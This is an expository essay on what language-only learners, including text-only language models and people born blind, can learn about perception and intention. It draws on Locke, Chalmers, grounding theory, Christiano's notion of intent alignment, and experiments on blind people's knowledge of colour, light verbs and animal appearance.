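# What Language-Only Learning Can Teach About Human Perception and Intention

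## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about how much people can learn from words alone about a sense they lack. The standard example comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who described a studious blind man in his *Essay* of 1690. The man had used his books and friends to learn the names of light and colours, and one day he announced that he understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked him what it was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

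Locke thought the answer failed, and argued that it had to. A definition explains a word by using several others, each standing for part of the idea. This works for ideas that have parts, so someone who knows the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn what one is from a description of its shape, its size and the order of its bands. But Locke held that the idea of scarlet is simple, meaning that it has no parts for a definition to list, so people can get it only through their eyes. Learning what causes the sensation doesn't help either. A blind man might perfectly understand a theory that light is a stream of tiny globules striking the back of the eye and still have no idea what light looks like, just as knowing the shape and motion of a sharp piece of steel gives no idea of the pain it causes.

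The blind man's answer made some sense, since plenty of sighted people also find the comparison between scarlet and the sound of a trumpet apt. In *Aligning sensations*, Spence and Di Stefano (2026) trace the pairing through Kandinsky and Oscar Wilde, and one explanation they consider is that the colour and the sound are both rousing. They also quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought such analogies were of little use for explaining sight to someone born blind, but allowed that the *structure* of perception might be easier to put into words, "even though something would be left out". How much language alone can teach about perception depends a good deal on how much that structure covers.

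Locke's view is a form of empiricism, the doctrine that our ideas come from experience. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, whose colour experiments tested this view, described its everyday version in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). In that version, a blind person can learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but lacks any deeper understanding of colour.

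The claim matters again because of language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. A text-only model learns only from written text. Many current systems are multimodal, which means they also learn from images, sound or video, but the text-only model is the clearer case. It is also a much more extreme case than Locke's, because the blind man had at least heard a trumpet. Yet people want such a model to describe a room so that a reader can picture it, notice that a colleague has misunderstood an email, and work out what a user wants when the request is badly worded.

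David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states the sceptical argument simply. Language models lack senses; genuine thought requires senses; so language models lack genuine thought. He finds versions of the second premise in Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume, but rejects it. He argues that a being that had never sensed anything could still think about arithmetic, logic or causes, and that if it could also read and write, it could learn a lot about the world from what people told it. But he concedes to Locke that such a being could not fully possess concepts like *red*, *painful* or *loud*, nor perhaps concepts of bodily actions like walking and dancing. So even if Chalmers is right that a being without senses could think, it remains unclear how well it could grasp human experience.

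### How a model learns from text

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next. Take the sentence "She peeled the banana and threw away the skin", cut off before its last word. The model turns the words so far into vectors (long lists of numbers) and computes from them a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose "skin" gets a probability of 0.2. The training procedure compares the prediction with the word that really comes next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that "skin" would get a higher probability in that context and other words a lower one. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, training pushes down the quantity

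$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to what actually followed. The procedure repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, put the figure at hundreds of billions of words for models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers usually add a further round of training on people's ratings of the model's answers.

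Distributional learning is learning what words mean from the contexts in which they occur. A language-only model is never shown a banana, but in its training text "banana" occurs near "peel", "ripe" and "yellow", and in contexts similar to those of "mango". Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Linguists had the underlying idea in the 1950s, that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it, and called it the distributional hypothesis. The term "distributional learning" applies to people as well as models, so a blind child who hears people call both fire engines and blood red may be doing some of it.

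### Concepts and grounding

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines a concept as an element of deliberate thought that a thinker can recombine with others. Someone with the concept *bird* can think that birds fly, that birds have feathers, or that there is a bird in the chimney, which may be a thought they have never had before. They can also use the concept to predict and act. Once they recognise the thing in the chimney as a bird, they expect it to flap about if disturbed, and open a window before lighting the fire.

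Shea separates the concept, which picks out something in the world, from the information that a thinker stores under it. That information can be badly wrong while the concept still picks out the same thing. A man who believes that arthritis can occur in his thigh muscle is still thinking about arthritis, the disease of the joints, which is why his belief is false. By the same reasoning, a person born blind can think and talk about the colour scarlet itself, however little he knows of it. When people ask whether his concept is any good, they mostly want to know about the information he stores under it.

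Some of that information is structural, meaning that it describes how the things in a domain relate, for instance that orange lies between red and yellow. Knowing this is different from having seen orange. *Consensus Paper* (2023), a joint statement by researchers who study abstract concepts, gives the example of a man blind from birth who wants his shirt to match his trousers. He can't touch or smell colours, but he can still dress well if he knows which colours go together and someone has told him which shirt is which. Philosophers make the same distinction with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. According to Chalmers, Mary has a partial concept of red through its mathematical structure and by deferring to people who have seen it, and she gains the rest of the concept when she leaves the room.

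Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world it is about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 by describing someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese, so it is hard to see how the learner could ever connect the characters to the things they refer to. A text-only model seems to be in the same position, with numbers in place of characters.

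But researchers use "grounding" in several senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five, two of which matter most here. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it is about, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both about the city. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to the senses and movements of whoever has it. For example, "football" may be tied to the feel of a kick and the sight of a pitch. Embodied grounding is a broader term for grounding that comes from having a body that senses, acts and feels. Harnad thought that sensory connections would solve his problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that tying a word to a stored image only ties one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the image about anything. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

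Words can also connect to things through other people. Most people who talk about Barack Obama have never met him. They got the name from speakers who got it from others, in a chain that ends at Obama himself, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why a language model's use of the name could not belong to the same chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a similar hope for models: people's dealings with the world have left traces in how words relate, and training may turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that this is enough, and imagined an octopus eavesdropping on a telegraph cable to show why. Even if they are wrong, a model could refer to Obama while knowing almost nothing about him, so settling the argument over reference would not settle how good the model's concepts are.

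### Beliefs, goals and intentions

The primatologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about chimpanzees. An individual has a theory of mind if he attributes mental states, such as beliefs and purposes, to himself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe those states directly, and because it can be used to make predictions. For example, if someone moves Anna's umbrella from the hall to the car while she is at lunch, anyone with a theory of mind expects her to look for it in the hall.

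A goal is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about. An intention adds a plan, which is what the person has decided to do to get there. A woman cutting up a wooden box may want what is inside it, or she may want kindling. Her movements are the same in both cases, so an onlooker who could describe every stroke of the saw would still not know which she wanted. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, since offering her the key is useful only if she is trying to open the box.

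Speech raises the same difficulty. Communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to bring about by saying something. For example, a guest who says it is chilly is probably asking for someone to shut the window. A host who only agrees has understood the words without recognizing the guest's intent.

Beliefs and intentions differ from colour in that people have no sense organ for detecting them in others, a difference Locke's argument does not address. Sighted people must infer them from what others do and say, so a learner confined to language may be at less of a disadvantage here than with scarlet. It may be at a greater disadvantage, however, if people understand others' aims by drawing on their own experience of wanting things and moving about to get them.

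### Intent alignment

An AI system that understood what people wanted would still have to act on it. The usual definition of alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later called this property "intent alignment", for example on the podcast AXRP (2021), to distinguish it from the many other things people mean by "alignment".

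The important word is "trying". In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, when the employer really prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, and knowing more would make him better at his job but not more aligned. The definition therefore doesn't require competence. It doesn't require good values either, since Christiano separates getting a system to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. An AI that faithfully served a swindler would be intent-aligned with the swindler, while an AI that overruled its operator for the good of humanity would not be aligned with that operator.

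Trying still requires some understanding. The assistant can be wrong about apples, but he could not try to do what his employer wants without some idea of what it is for someone to want something. Christiano similarly concedes that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it is too limited to recognise or communicate with its operator. An aligned system would also have to decide when to ask the operator a question. It would weigh how much the choice matters to the operator, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. These are all guesses about a mind. Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise, and finds the phrase "what the operator wants" even more troublesome than "trying".

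### Three questions and a test

The subject divides into three questions, and evidence on one of them may say little about the others:

1. Can language alone give a learner adequate concepts of what people perceive?
2. Can language alone give a learner adequate concepts of what people believe, want and intend?
3. Is having such a concept enough to make a system act on it?

A "yes" to the question about intentions would not imply a "yes" to the question about action. A good confidence trickster has excellent concepts of hope and belief. He knows exactly what his victim hopes for and believes, and he uses that knowledge against her.

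"Adequate" needs a test, or the first two questions will become disputes about wording. A workable test has three parts. First, the learner's judgements should match those of people with full experience roughly as well as those people match one another, since even sighted people disagree about colours such as turquoise. Second, the judgements should extend to new cases, because a learner could memorise that bananas are yellow and still be unable to judge the colour of a fruit it had never heard of. Third, the concept should guide action, as when the blind man picks a shirt. The trickster also passes this third part, which requires only that the learner can use the concept when it has some reason to. Whether a system will use the concept on a person's behalf is a separate question, that of intent alignment.

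The test is meant to show what a learner can do without the relevant experience. Locke would object that it leaves out the experience itself, which was his subject, and he would be right. Nobody thinks that a description of scarlet makes a blind man see it, and if having the concept just means having had the experience, the answer is "no" and there is nothing to investigate.

### Learners who lack one source of evidence

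Most people learn from several sources at once. A sighted child sees tomatoes, eats them, and hears adults call them red, and no one can tell afterwards which of these taught her what. Researchers can separate these sources by studying people who lack one of them. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) explains that if learning language depended critically on sight, blind children should show substantial delays. The same reasoning applies to deaf children who grow up without early access to language, people born without limbs, and people who have never felt pain.

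If people without sight acquire some piece of knowledge, then sight is not necessary for acquiring it, but sighted people may still use sight when they think about it. Theories of embodied cognition hold that people think partly by re-running sensory and motor experience. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) distinguishes three possibilities: this re-running is strictly necessary, useful but dispensable, or irrelevant. A blind person's success rules out only the claim that visual re-running is necessary. Failure is harder to interpret, because it might come from the missing sense or from something that accompanies blindness, such as having had fewer conversations about colour or less reason to care about it.

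Drawing conclusions about language models from blind people requires even more caution. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out that blind people, unlike language models, have touch, hearing and the other senses. Even Helen Keller could touch, taste and smell, and Chalmers notes that she was not born deaf or blind. He knows of no human being who has lacked every sense from birth, and doubts that such a person would ever come to think. So no known human case matches the text-only model. The closest comparison is probably what blind people know about colour, because they can learn little about it through their other senses.

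## What people born blind know about colour

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl born blind, and reported in 1985 that she understood colours to be properties of physical things, which sighted people could perceive and she could not. Some early educational psychologists had called blind people's words for colour and light "verbalisms", because they thought blind speakers had picked them up from others and attached no meaning to them. Kelli also attached meaning to words about seeing. When someone told her to look, at age four, she held out her hands to feel the object, but she did not treat seeing as just touching. When the psychologists asked her to make sure that her mother couldn't see an object, she hid it in her pocket.

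Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) retell the case in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, along with Landau and Gleitman's idea of how a blind child could learn words like "look" and "see". English speakers say "look at" but not "see at", and "I see that it's late" but not "I look that it's late". A child who notices this can tell the two verbs apart by their grammar and has a first clue to what each means.

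Kelli learned these words at about the same age as sighted children, but she was only one child. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used parents' reports to compare 36 toddlers born blind with 72 sighted toddlers who had vocabularies of the same size. The blind toddlers were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see". They were also older, averaging 32 months against 24, because most blind children build vocabulary more slowly. So children seem to find it harder to start using words for things they can't perceive, though some do so before they are two.

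Adults born blind can understand words about seeing. Landau and Gleitman asked a woman born blind to define twenty verbs about seeing. She explained that noticing something means seeing it and also taking it in, and that someone could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour.

### Maps of colour

Definitions are a poor measure of what people know because they leave so much out. Someone describing a zebra will mention its stripes but probably not its mouth. Researchers therefore ask people to compare things, an approach the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested in 1970. People can say almost nothing about what orange is like in itself, but they can easily report that it is more like red than like blue.

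In the simplest version, a volunteer rates every pair of colour words for similarity, perhaps from 1 to 7. Nine colours make 36 pairs. The researchers convert each rating into a distance, with similar colours close together, and a computer then looks for an arrangement of points whose distances fit the ratings as well as possible. It is like reconstructing a map of a country from a table of the distances between its towns. Statisticians call the technique multidimensional scaling. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the rated distance between colours $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is their distance on the map, the computer tries to minimise the "stress",

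$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}},$$

which is zero when the map reproduces the ratings perfectly. Nobody tells the computer that colours form a wheel. But sighted people's ratings produce one anyway, running from red through orange and yellow round to violet, which lies close to both blue and red.

Marmor collected these ratings from blind people in 1978, as did Shepard and Cooper in 1992 and Saysani and colleagues in 2018. According to Bedny and colleagues' summary, blind people's average ratings also form something like a colour wheel, but individuals vary much more than sighted people do. Some blind adults reproduce the wheel, while others give idiosyncratic judgements that are far from it.

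The average colour map of a group of blind people can be more accurate than a typical member's, because their different mistakes partly cancel out and leave what the group has in common. For Locke's question, though, the individuals who get the colour wheel right matter more than the average, since they learned it without ever seeing a colour.

The same pattern appears when people associate colours with other qualities. Saysani and colleagues later asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, reanalysed the answers and found that the two groups' ratings were very similar. Both groups rated red as hot and aggressive, blue as cold and white as clean. But the blind participants agreed with each other less, scoring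 0.35 compared with 0.49 for the sighted participants on a measure that reaches 1 when everybody gives the same ratings. The sighted score is not very high either, since questions such as whether brown is jealous have no correct answer.

In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), blind and sighted volunteers matched musical tones of different pitch to the names of colours. The two groups chose much the same tones, except that the blind volunteers did not separate red from green. Those two colours look about as different as any to most sighted people, so this is a gap in the blind group's structural knowledge of colour, or at least in what they could express by choosing a tone.

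### Why two stop signs match

A person could know exactly how all the colours relate to one another and still not know why lemons are all much the same colour when cars are not. In 2021, Judy Kim, Brianna Aheimer, Verónica Montané Manrara and Marina Bedny tested whether 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people understood such differences. They chose three kinds of object: natural ones, such as lemons; manufactured ones whose colour serves no purpose, such as cars; and manufactured ones whose colour serves a purpose, such as stop signs.

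They began by asking for the common colours of real objects, 54 of them over the whole study. To measure how far a group agreed about an object, they used the index

$$D=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_i$ is the number of people who gave colour word $i$. This is the chance that two answers picked at random will be the same. If 20 people all say "yellow", $D$ is 1. If ten say "yellow" and the other ten each say something different, it falls to 0.24.

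Blind people agreed much less than sighted people about the colours of all three kinds of object. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, while nearly all the sighted participants did. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues) reports that about half of the blind participants called carrots orange, compared with all of the sighted participants. The blind participants often lacked isolated facts about colour, which are commonly thought to be all that blind people know about it.

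People born blind did much better on the deeper questions. Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that two lemons picked at random would be the same colour, or two cars, or two stop signs. Both groups thought the lemons and the stop signs would probably match and the cars probably wouldn't. To check that people weren't simply calling natural things uniform in every way, the researchers also asked whether two people would do the same thing with an object. The pattern reversed, with both groups expecting two people to use a car for the same purpose, but not a leaf.

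The next experiment used invented objects, so nobody could have seen or heard of them before. Participants imagined exploring a remote island whose people had their own gems and gadgets, including green "Enly" gems used for power and yellow "Kanpas" for spraying odourless chemicals in the home. After being told about one object, they judged how likely it was that the next of its kind would be the same colour. Again, both groups thought a match was more likely for natural objects, and for manufactured objects whose colour served a purpose, than for manufactured objects whose colour did not matter.

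The results for invented objects also help explain a small difference between the groups on the real ones. Kim and colleagues measured effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of giving a higher rating. With real objects, the gap between things like lemons and things like cars was 4.3 for sighted people and 3.3 for blind people. With invented objects, it was 2.4 for both. The blind participants seem to have had the same general idea as the sighted participants of why colours vary, but to have been less sure of the facts about particular fruits and animals.

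Finally, the researchers asked why things have the colours they have. Around a third of each group said that a natural object just is that way, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis turning plants green. For manufactured objects whose colour serves no purpose, the most common explanation in both groups was somebody's taste, given by 64% of one group and 44% of the other. When the colour did serve a purpose, about half of each group attributed it to convention and a quarter said it made the object easier to see.

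Kim and colleagues concluded that blind and sighted people share an intuitive theory of colour, an everyday causal model of why things have the colours they do, and can use it to infer what they have not observed. Such a theory meets the requirement that an adequate concept should extend to new cases. How blind people acquire the theory, and whether they infer what animals look like in a similar way, are separate questions.

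I think the questions about lemons and cars test very little understanding of colour. Anyone who knows that natural kinds tend to be uniform, and that manufacturers offer a choice, could answer most of them without knowing that colour has anything to do with eyes. The same reasoning would work for texture. I think the questions about stop signs do test an understanding of colour, because people have to understand that it can carry a message to someone who sees it from a distance.

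People call blueberries blue even though they are pale inside. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny described invented objects that had one colour inside and another outside, or one by day and another by night, and asked 20 people born blind and 15 sighted people which colour word fitted. Both groups chose the outside colour and the daytime colour, but switched to the night-time colour if the object was meant for use at night. Answering this way requires thinking about who will be looking at the object and when.

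Bedny and Kim, in *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, asked whether blind people know that colours come in degrees. One red mug can be redder than another, but it is odd to call a red mug redder than a blue one. Blind and sighted adults both rated "redder" most natural for comparing two red things, least natural for red and blue, and in between for red and purple. The similarity of the colours affected sighted people's ratings more than blind people's.

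### Verbs of light and looking

Bedny and colleagues also tested verbs, where blind people have come closest to sighted people. Their 25 blind and 22 sighted volunteers each rated 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity of meaning, which took six to eight hours spread over several weeks. The list included verbs for looking, such as "peek", "stare" and "glimpse", and verbs for giving off light, such as "sparkle", "glow" and "flash". The researchers also included vegetable names used as verbs, such as "to carrot" and "to potato", to check that volunteers were still paying attention.

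The researchers also collected ratings online from a separate group of 266 sighted people, a benchmark that most of the colour studies lacked. They could then test whether blind people differed from this group any more than a second sample of sighted people did. They compared the groups' average ratings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two groups rank the pairs by similarity in exactly the same order.

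| Verbs | Sighted volunteers and online group | Blind volunteers and online group |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ("peek", "stare") | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Giving off light ("sparkle", "glow") | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The similarity held for individuals as well as for group averages. A single blind person's ratings matched those of the online group about as closely as a single sighted person's did, and the blind volunteers agreed with one another as much as the sighted volunteers did. Blind and sighted volunteers both separated long, intense looking ("stare", "gawk") from quick looks ("peek", "glance"). They also both arranged the verbs for light by brightness and steadiness, placing "flash" near "blaze" in brightness and near "twinkle" in steadiness.

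Blind people agree with sighted people about these verbs as closely as sighted people agree with each other, which isn't true of the colours of fruit. Hauptman and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.85 between blind and sighted people's ratings of light verbs, close to the 0.88 for verbs about sounds and about actions of the hand and mouth. The blind participants agreed less among themselves than the sighted participants did, but this was true of verbs in general and not especially of light verbs.

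Hauptman and colleagues suggest that people born blind learn verbs such as "sparkle" more easily than the colour of a carrot because light verbs vary in only a couple of ways, so there is less to learn. Another possible reason is that brightness and steadiness have counterparts in hearing, since a sound can be loud or soft, constant or intermittent. Hauptman and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because it is unclear what a blind person could hear or feel that would make shining more like glowing than like flashing. But a blind person who has learned from conversation that flashing is brief and repeated already knows what brief, repeated events are like, while a text-only model would have to learn that from text as well.

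One objection to the method is that blind people might rate "peek" and "glance" as similar only because they have heard the two words in similar sentences. Bedny and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because similarity ratings predict how people do on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird, and because blind people use visual words sensibly in conversation. These are good reasons to think the ratings reflect meaning, but they don't rule out that people learned the meaning from such sentences.

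### Two codes in the brain

Blind and sighted people might give similar answers by drawing on different kinds of knowledge. A sighted person could decide that orange is like red by picturing both colours, while a blind person relies on what other people have said. Researchers have investigated this with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood supply.

Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, scanned 12 blind and 14 sighted people in Beijing while they listened to Mandarin words. They paired words for things blind people can't perceive with related words for things they can: "rainbow" with "rain", "red" with "square", "island" with "beach". They also included concrete words like "cup" and abstract ones like "freedom". The important differences were in the anterior temporal lobe, a region near the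 front of the side of the brain that helps store the meanings of words. Its upper part responded more to words like "rainbow" than to words like "rain" in blind people, but not in sighted people. A part further down the side responded more to words like "freedom" than to words like "rainbow", and the inner part responded more to words for things people could perceive.

Alfonso Caramazza, the senior researcher, says in the BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) that blind people know what "red" means in the way that everyone knows what "justice" means, by hearing and reading about it. That may be right about how they learn it, but his own results suggest that the two concepts are not quite alike afterwards. The brain distinguished between "freedom", which is not an object anyone could point to, and "rainbow", which is an object even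 for people who can't see it.

In 2020, Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues found knowledge of object colours in two brain regions. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, identify these as the posterior fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, and the upper anterior temporal lobe. The temporal area held colour knowledge in both sighted and blind people, but the visual area held it only in sighted people. Drawing on findings like these, Bi proposed a general account in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021), in which the brain stores knowledge in one code derived from the senses and another derived from language. On this account, sighted people have both codes for colour, and blind people have only the one from language.

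Blind people might make sense of colours by privately matching them to sounds or textures, as Locke's blind man matched scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. Their colour knowledge would then rest on the senses. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which sighted and blind people judged the similarity of colour words in a brain scanner. Brain areas respond less when something similar comes twice in a row, so researchers can find the areas that register how similar two colours are. In sighted people this was a visual area that processes colour, and in blind people it was an area associated with language. This counts against sensory matching as the usual method, though some individuals may still use it.

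The brain's two codes for colour may not extend to other visible things. Hauptman and colleagues scanned 21 blind and 22 sighted people, all wearing blindfolds, as they compared pairs of words such as "to sparkle" and "to glow". A region on the left side of the brain that responds to event words was equally active for light verbs in both groups. A computer program trained on activity in that region could distinguish verbs of light, sound, hand and mouth better than chance, and did so equally well in both groups. The researchers found no sign that light verbs or animal names activated early visual areas more in sighted people than in blind people.

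One proposed explanation is that a concept has a core that everyone shares, along with optional sensory routines for recognising examples. Sighted people might use those routines only when a question requires it. In one earlier study, brain areas involved in colour perception became active when sighted people had to decide whether a school bus is closer in colour to egg yolk or to butter. If this explanation is right, much of what sighted people think about colour doesn't depend on these sensory routines.

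The scans can't settle that, because they show where activity occurs much better than what it represents. The same region could hold visual information in sighted people and information from language in blind people. Hauptman and colleagues concede that their data do not exclude this, although they see no positive evidence for it. Activity in a visual area also doesn't prove that a sighted person needs that area to answer the question, since they may be picturing a banana after remembering that it is yellow.

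### What Mary lacks

Frank Jackson, the philosopher who invented Mary in 1982, argued that when she left her room she would learn what it is like to see red. He concluded that the physical facts she already knew could not be all the facts. The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that she gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight, rather than a new fact. On either view, Mary's books did not give her what she gains by seeing red, and conversation does not give it to someone born blind. Caramazza, in an article on Medical Xpress (2019), calls it a private experience that scientists do not know how to address.

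Researchers can test whether a lack of visual experience of colour changes people's judgements. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 blind and 46 sighted people in Italy and Belgium some odd questions, such as which colour is heavier, red or yellow, whether boulders are sweet or sour, and whether lemons are slow or fast. Not all the blind participants were born blind, but all were blind before the age of three, and none reported any visual memory of colour.

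Judging from the published statistics, 42 of the 46 sighted people and 31 of the 46 blind people thought red was heavier than yellow, where guessing would give about 23 in each group. Blindness did not weaken such associations in general, because slightly more blind than sighted people called a boulder sour. Barilari and colleagues conclude that language can teach the link between colour and weight, and that seeing colours strengthens it.

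But Mary would not show this weakness, because she would have read that most people find red heavier than yellow and could give the usual answer without having seen either colour. The blind volunteers had never experienced colours, and they also knew less about them than sighted people did. For example, red is usually darker than yellow, and sighted people tend to find darker colours heavier. A blind person who has never heard that red is darker than yellow could learn it from one sentence.

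People born blind may have less use than sighted people for what they know about colour, since they can pick out a lemon, for example, by its smell and feel. In an experiment in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Colour does influence how similar sighted people find such foods. In interviews for *Non-visual colour*, people who had never seen colour had detailed knowledge of it, and even favourite colours, and used it to get along with sighted people. But colour was more abstract to them and mattered little in their personal lives.

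A training experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could teach blind volunteers how light or dark each colour is, along with whatever else sighted people can tell them about it, and then ask again whether red is heavier than yellow. If as many of them chose red as in the sighted group, the earlier difference would have come from missing information. If the difference remained, the experience of seeing colour would be a more likely cause.

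## How people born blind work out the look of things from words

A person born blind who knows that crows have feathers could have learned it in three ways. Somebody may have told her. She may have picked it up from how people talk about crows, without anyone saying it outright. Or she may have worked it out from knowing that crows are birds. All three depend on language, but each would leave different gaps in her knowledge and lead to different mistakes. Researchers have used those gaps and mistakes to find out which ways people rely on.

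### Three ways to learn from words

The simplest way for a person born blind to learn what something looks like is to be told. A sighted person says that elephants are grey, and the listener remembers it. Someone who learned mainly this way would know most about whatever sighted people find easiest to describe and bother to mention. If nobody had ever told her what an object looked like, she would have to guess.

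Distributional learning doesn't require anyone to state a fact. A listener could come to associate crows with feathers just from hearing people talk about crows much as they talk about other birds. What she believes will then depend on which words people use together, even when that misleads her. If people mention black sheep more often than white ones, for example, she should tend to think that sheep are black.

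Inference from an intuitive theory combines two pieces of knowledge. A listener who knows that an ostrich is a bird, and that birds have feathers, can conclude that ostriches have feathers. For manufactured objects, she might reason from purpose instead, as people born blind did when they judged whether two stop signs would match. This account predicts that she will agree with sighted people whenever an object's appearance depends on its kind or purpose, even if that appearance is hard to describe. It also predicts that she can judge objects she has never heard of, but that she will make mistakes about exceptions to her rules.

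### Hippos with fur

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested whether blind people learn what animals look like mainly by being told or by inference. They gave 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of animals in Braille or print. Participants ordered 13 animals by size and 15 by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles three times, by shape, skin texture and colour, and described each pile. In two further tasks, they chose which of three animals differed most in shape from the others, and said whether an animal had scales, feathers, skin or fur.

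Kim and colleagues used sighted people's descriptions of the piles to measure how easily they could put each property into words. Their index, $D$, is the chance that two words picked at random will match. Colour was easiest, because nearly everyone used labels like "white" or "black and white". Shape was hardest. People described it at length and often mentioned features that several piles shared, such as having four legs.

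Blind people differed most from sighted people on colour, the opposite of what we would expect if they learned mainly by being told. The last two columns below give the average correlation between one person's piles and those of the sighted group.

| Property | Match between sighted people's descriptions | One sighted person and the sighted group | One blind person and the sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
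| Shape | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

When sorting animals into piles by colour, sighted people consistently grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink. Blind volunteers' piles showed no such groups, and none of them sorted by colour as a sighted person would. But on size, height, shape and texture, more than 30% of the blind volunteers gave answers that the researchers could not distinguish from sighted people's.

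Half of the blind volunteers wrongly said that hippos have fur, and 45% said the same of rhinos, while almost all the sighted volunteers said that both have skin. Anyone who knew that hippos are land mammals but had never seen one would expect fur. Similarly, 55% of the blind volunteers said that sharks have scales, which follows from sharks being fish, while most of the sighted volunteers said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

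When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the others have long necks and long legs. But 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Blind people seem to have relied on how closely animals are related even when judging colour, where this doesn't work. The way they sorted animals by colour correlated weakly with relatedness (0.21), whereas the way sighted people did so did not (0.03).

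Locke would have explained the results differently. He thought a blind man could learn a statue's shape from a description, because touch had already taught him about shapes, but could not learn its colour. Words for shapes might therefore mean more to blind people and be easier to remember. Kim and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule this out. But blind people can feel texture too, and Locke's view doesn't explain why people would think a hippo feels like a bear.

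Touch may help blind people less with animals than with other things. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rated how strongly people experience various things through each sense. The blind volunteers rated touch higher than the sighted volunteers did for food, fabrics, musical instruments and things with a strong smell, but not for animals.

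### Black sheep and green bananas

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan soon objected, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, that Kim and colleagues had underestimated how much people could learn from ordinary talk. They took word vectors from programs that learn by predicting which words appear near each other and that have no built-in ability to reason. They measured, for instance, whether the vector for "shark" lay closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The vectors partly matched the judgements of both blind and sighted people, though they captured colour much less well than shape. They also captured which animals are related, which matters because someone who infers that ostriches have feathers must already have learned, presumably from language, that ostriches are birds.

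Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, agreed that language was the likely source of blind people's knowledge of appearance, but disputed that people learn from it as these programs do. On every property, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the programs' word vectors. The vectors also led to mistakes that people never made, such as giving goldfish feathers. People can also make inferences about a new word immediately. Anyone who hears that "florbs" are a kind of bird can say that florbs have wings, whereas a distributional learner would first need to encounter the word in a range of sentences.

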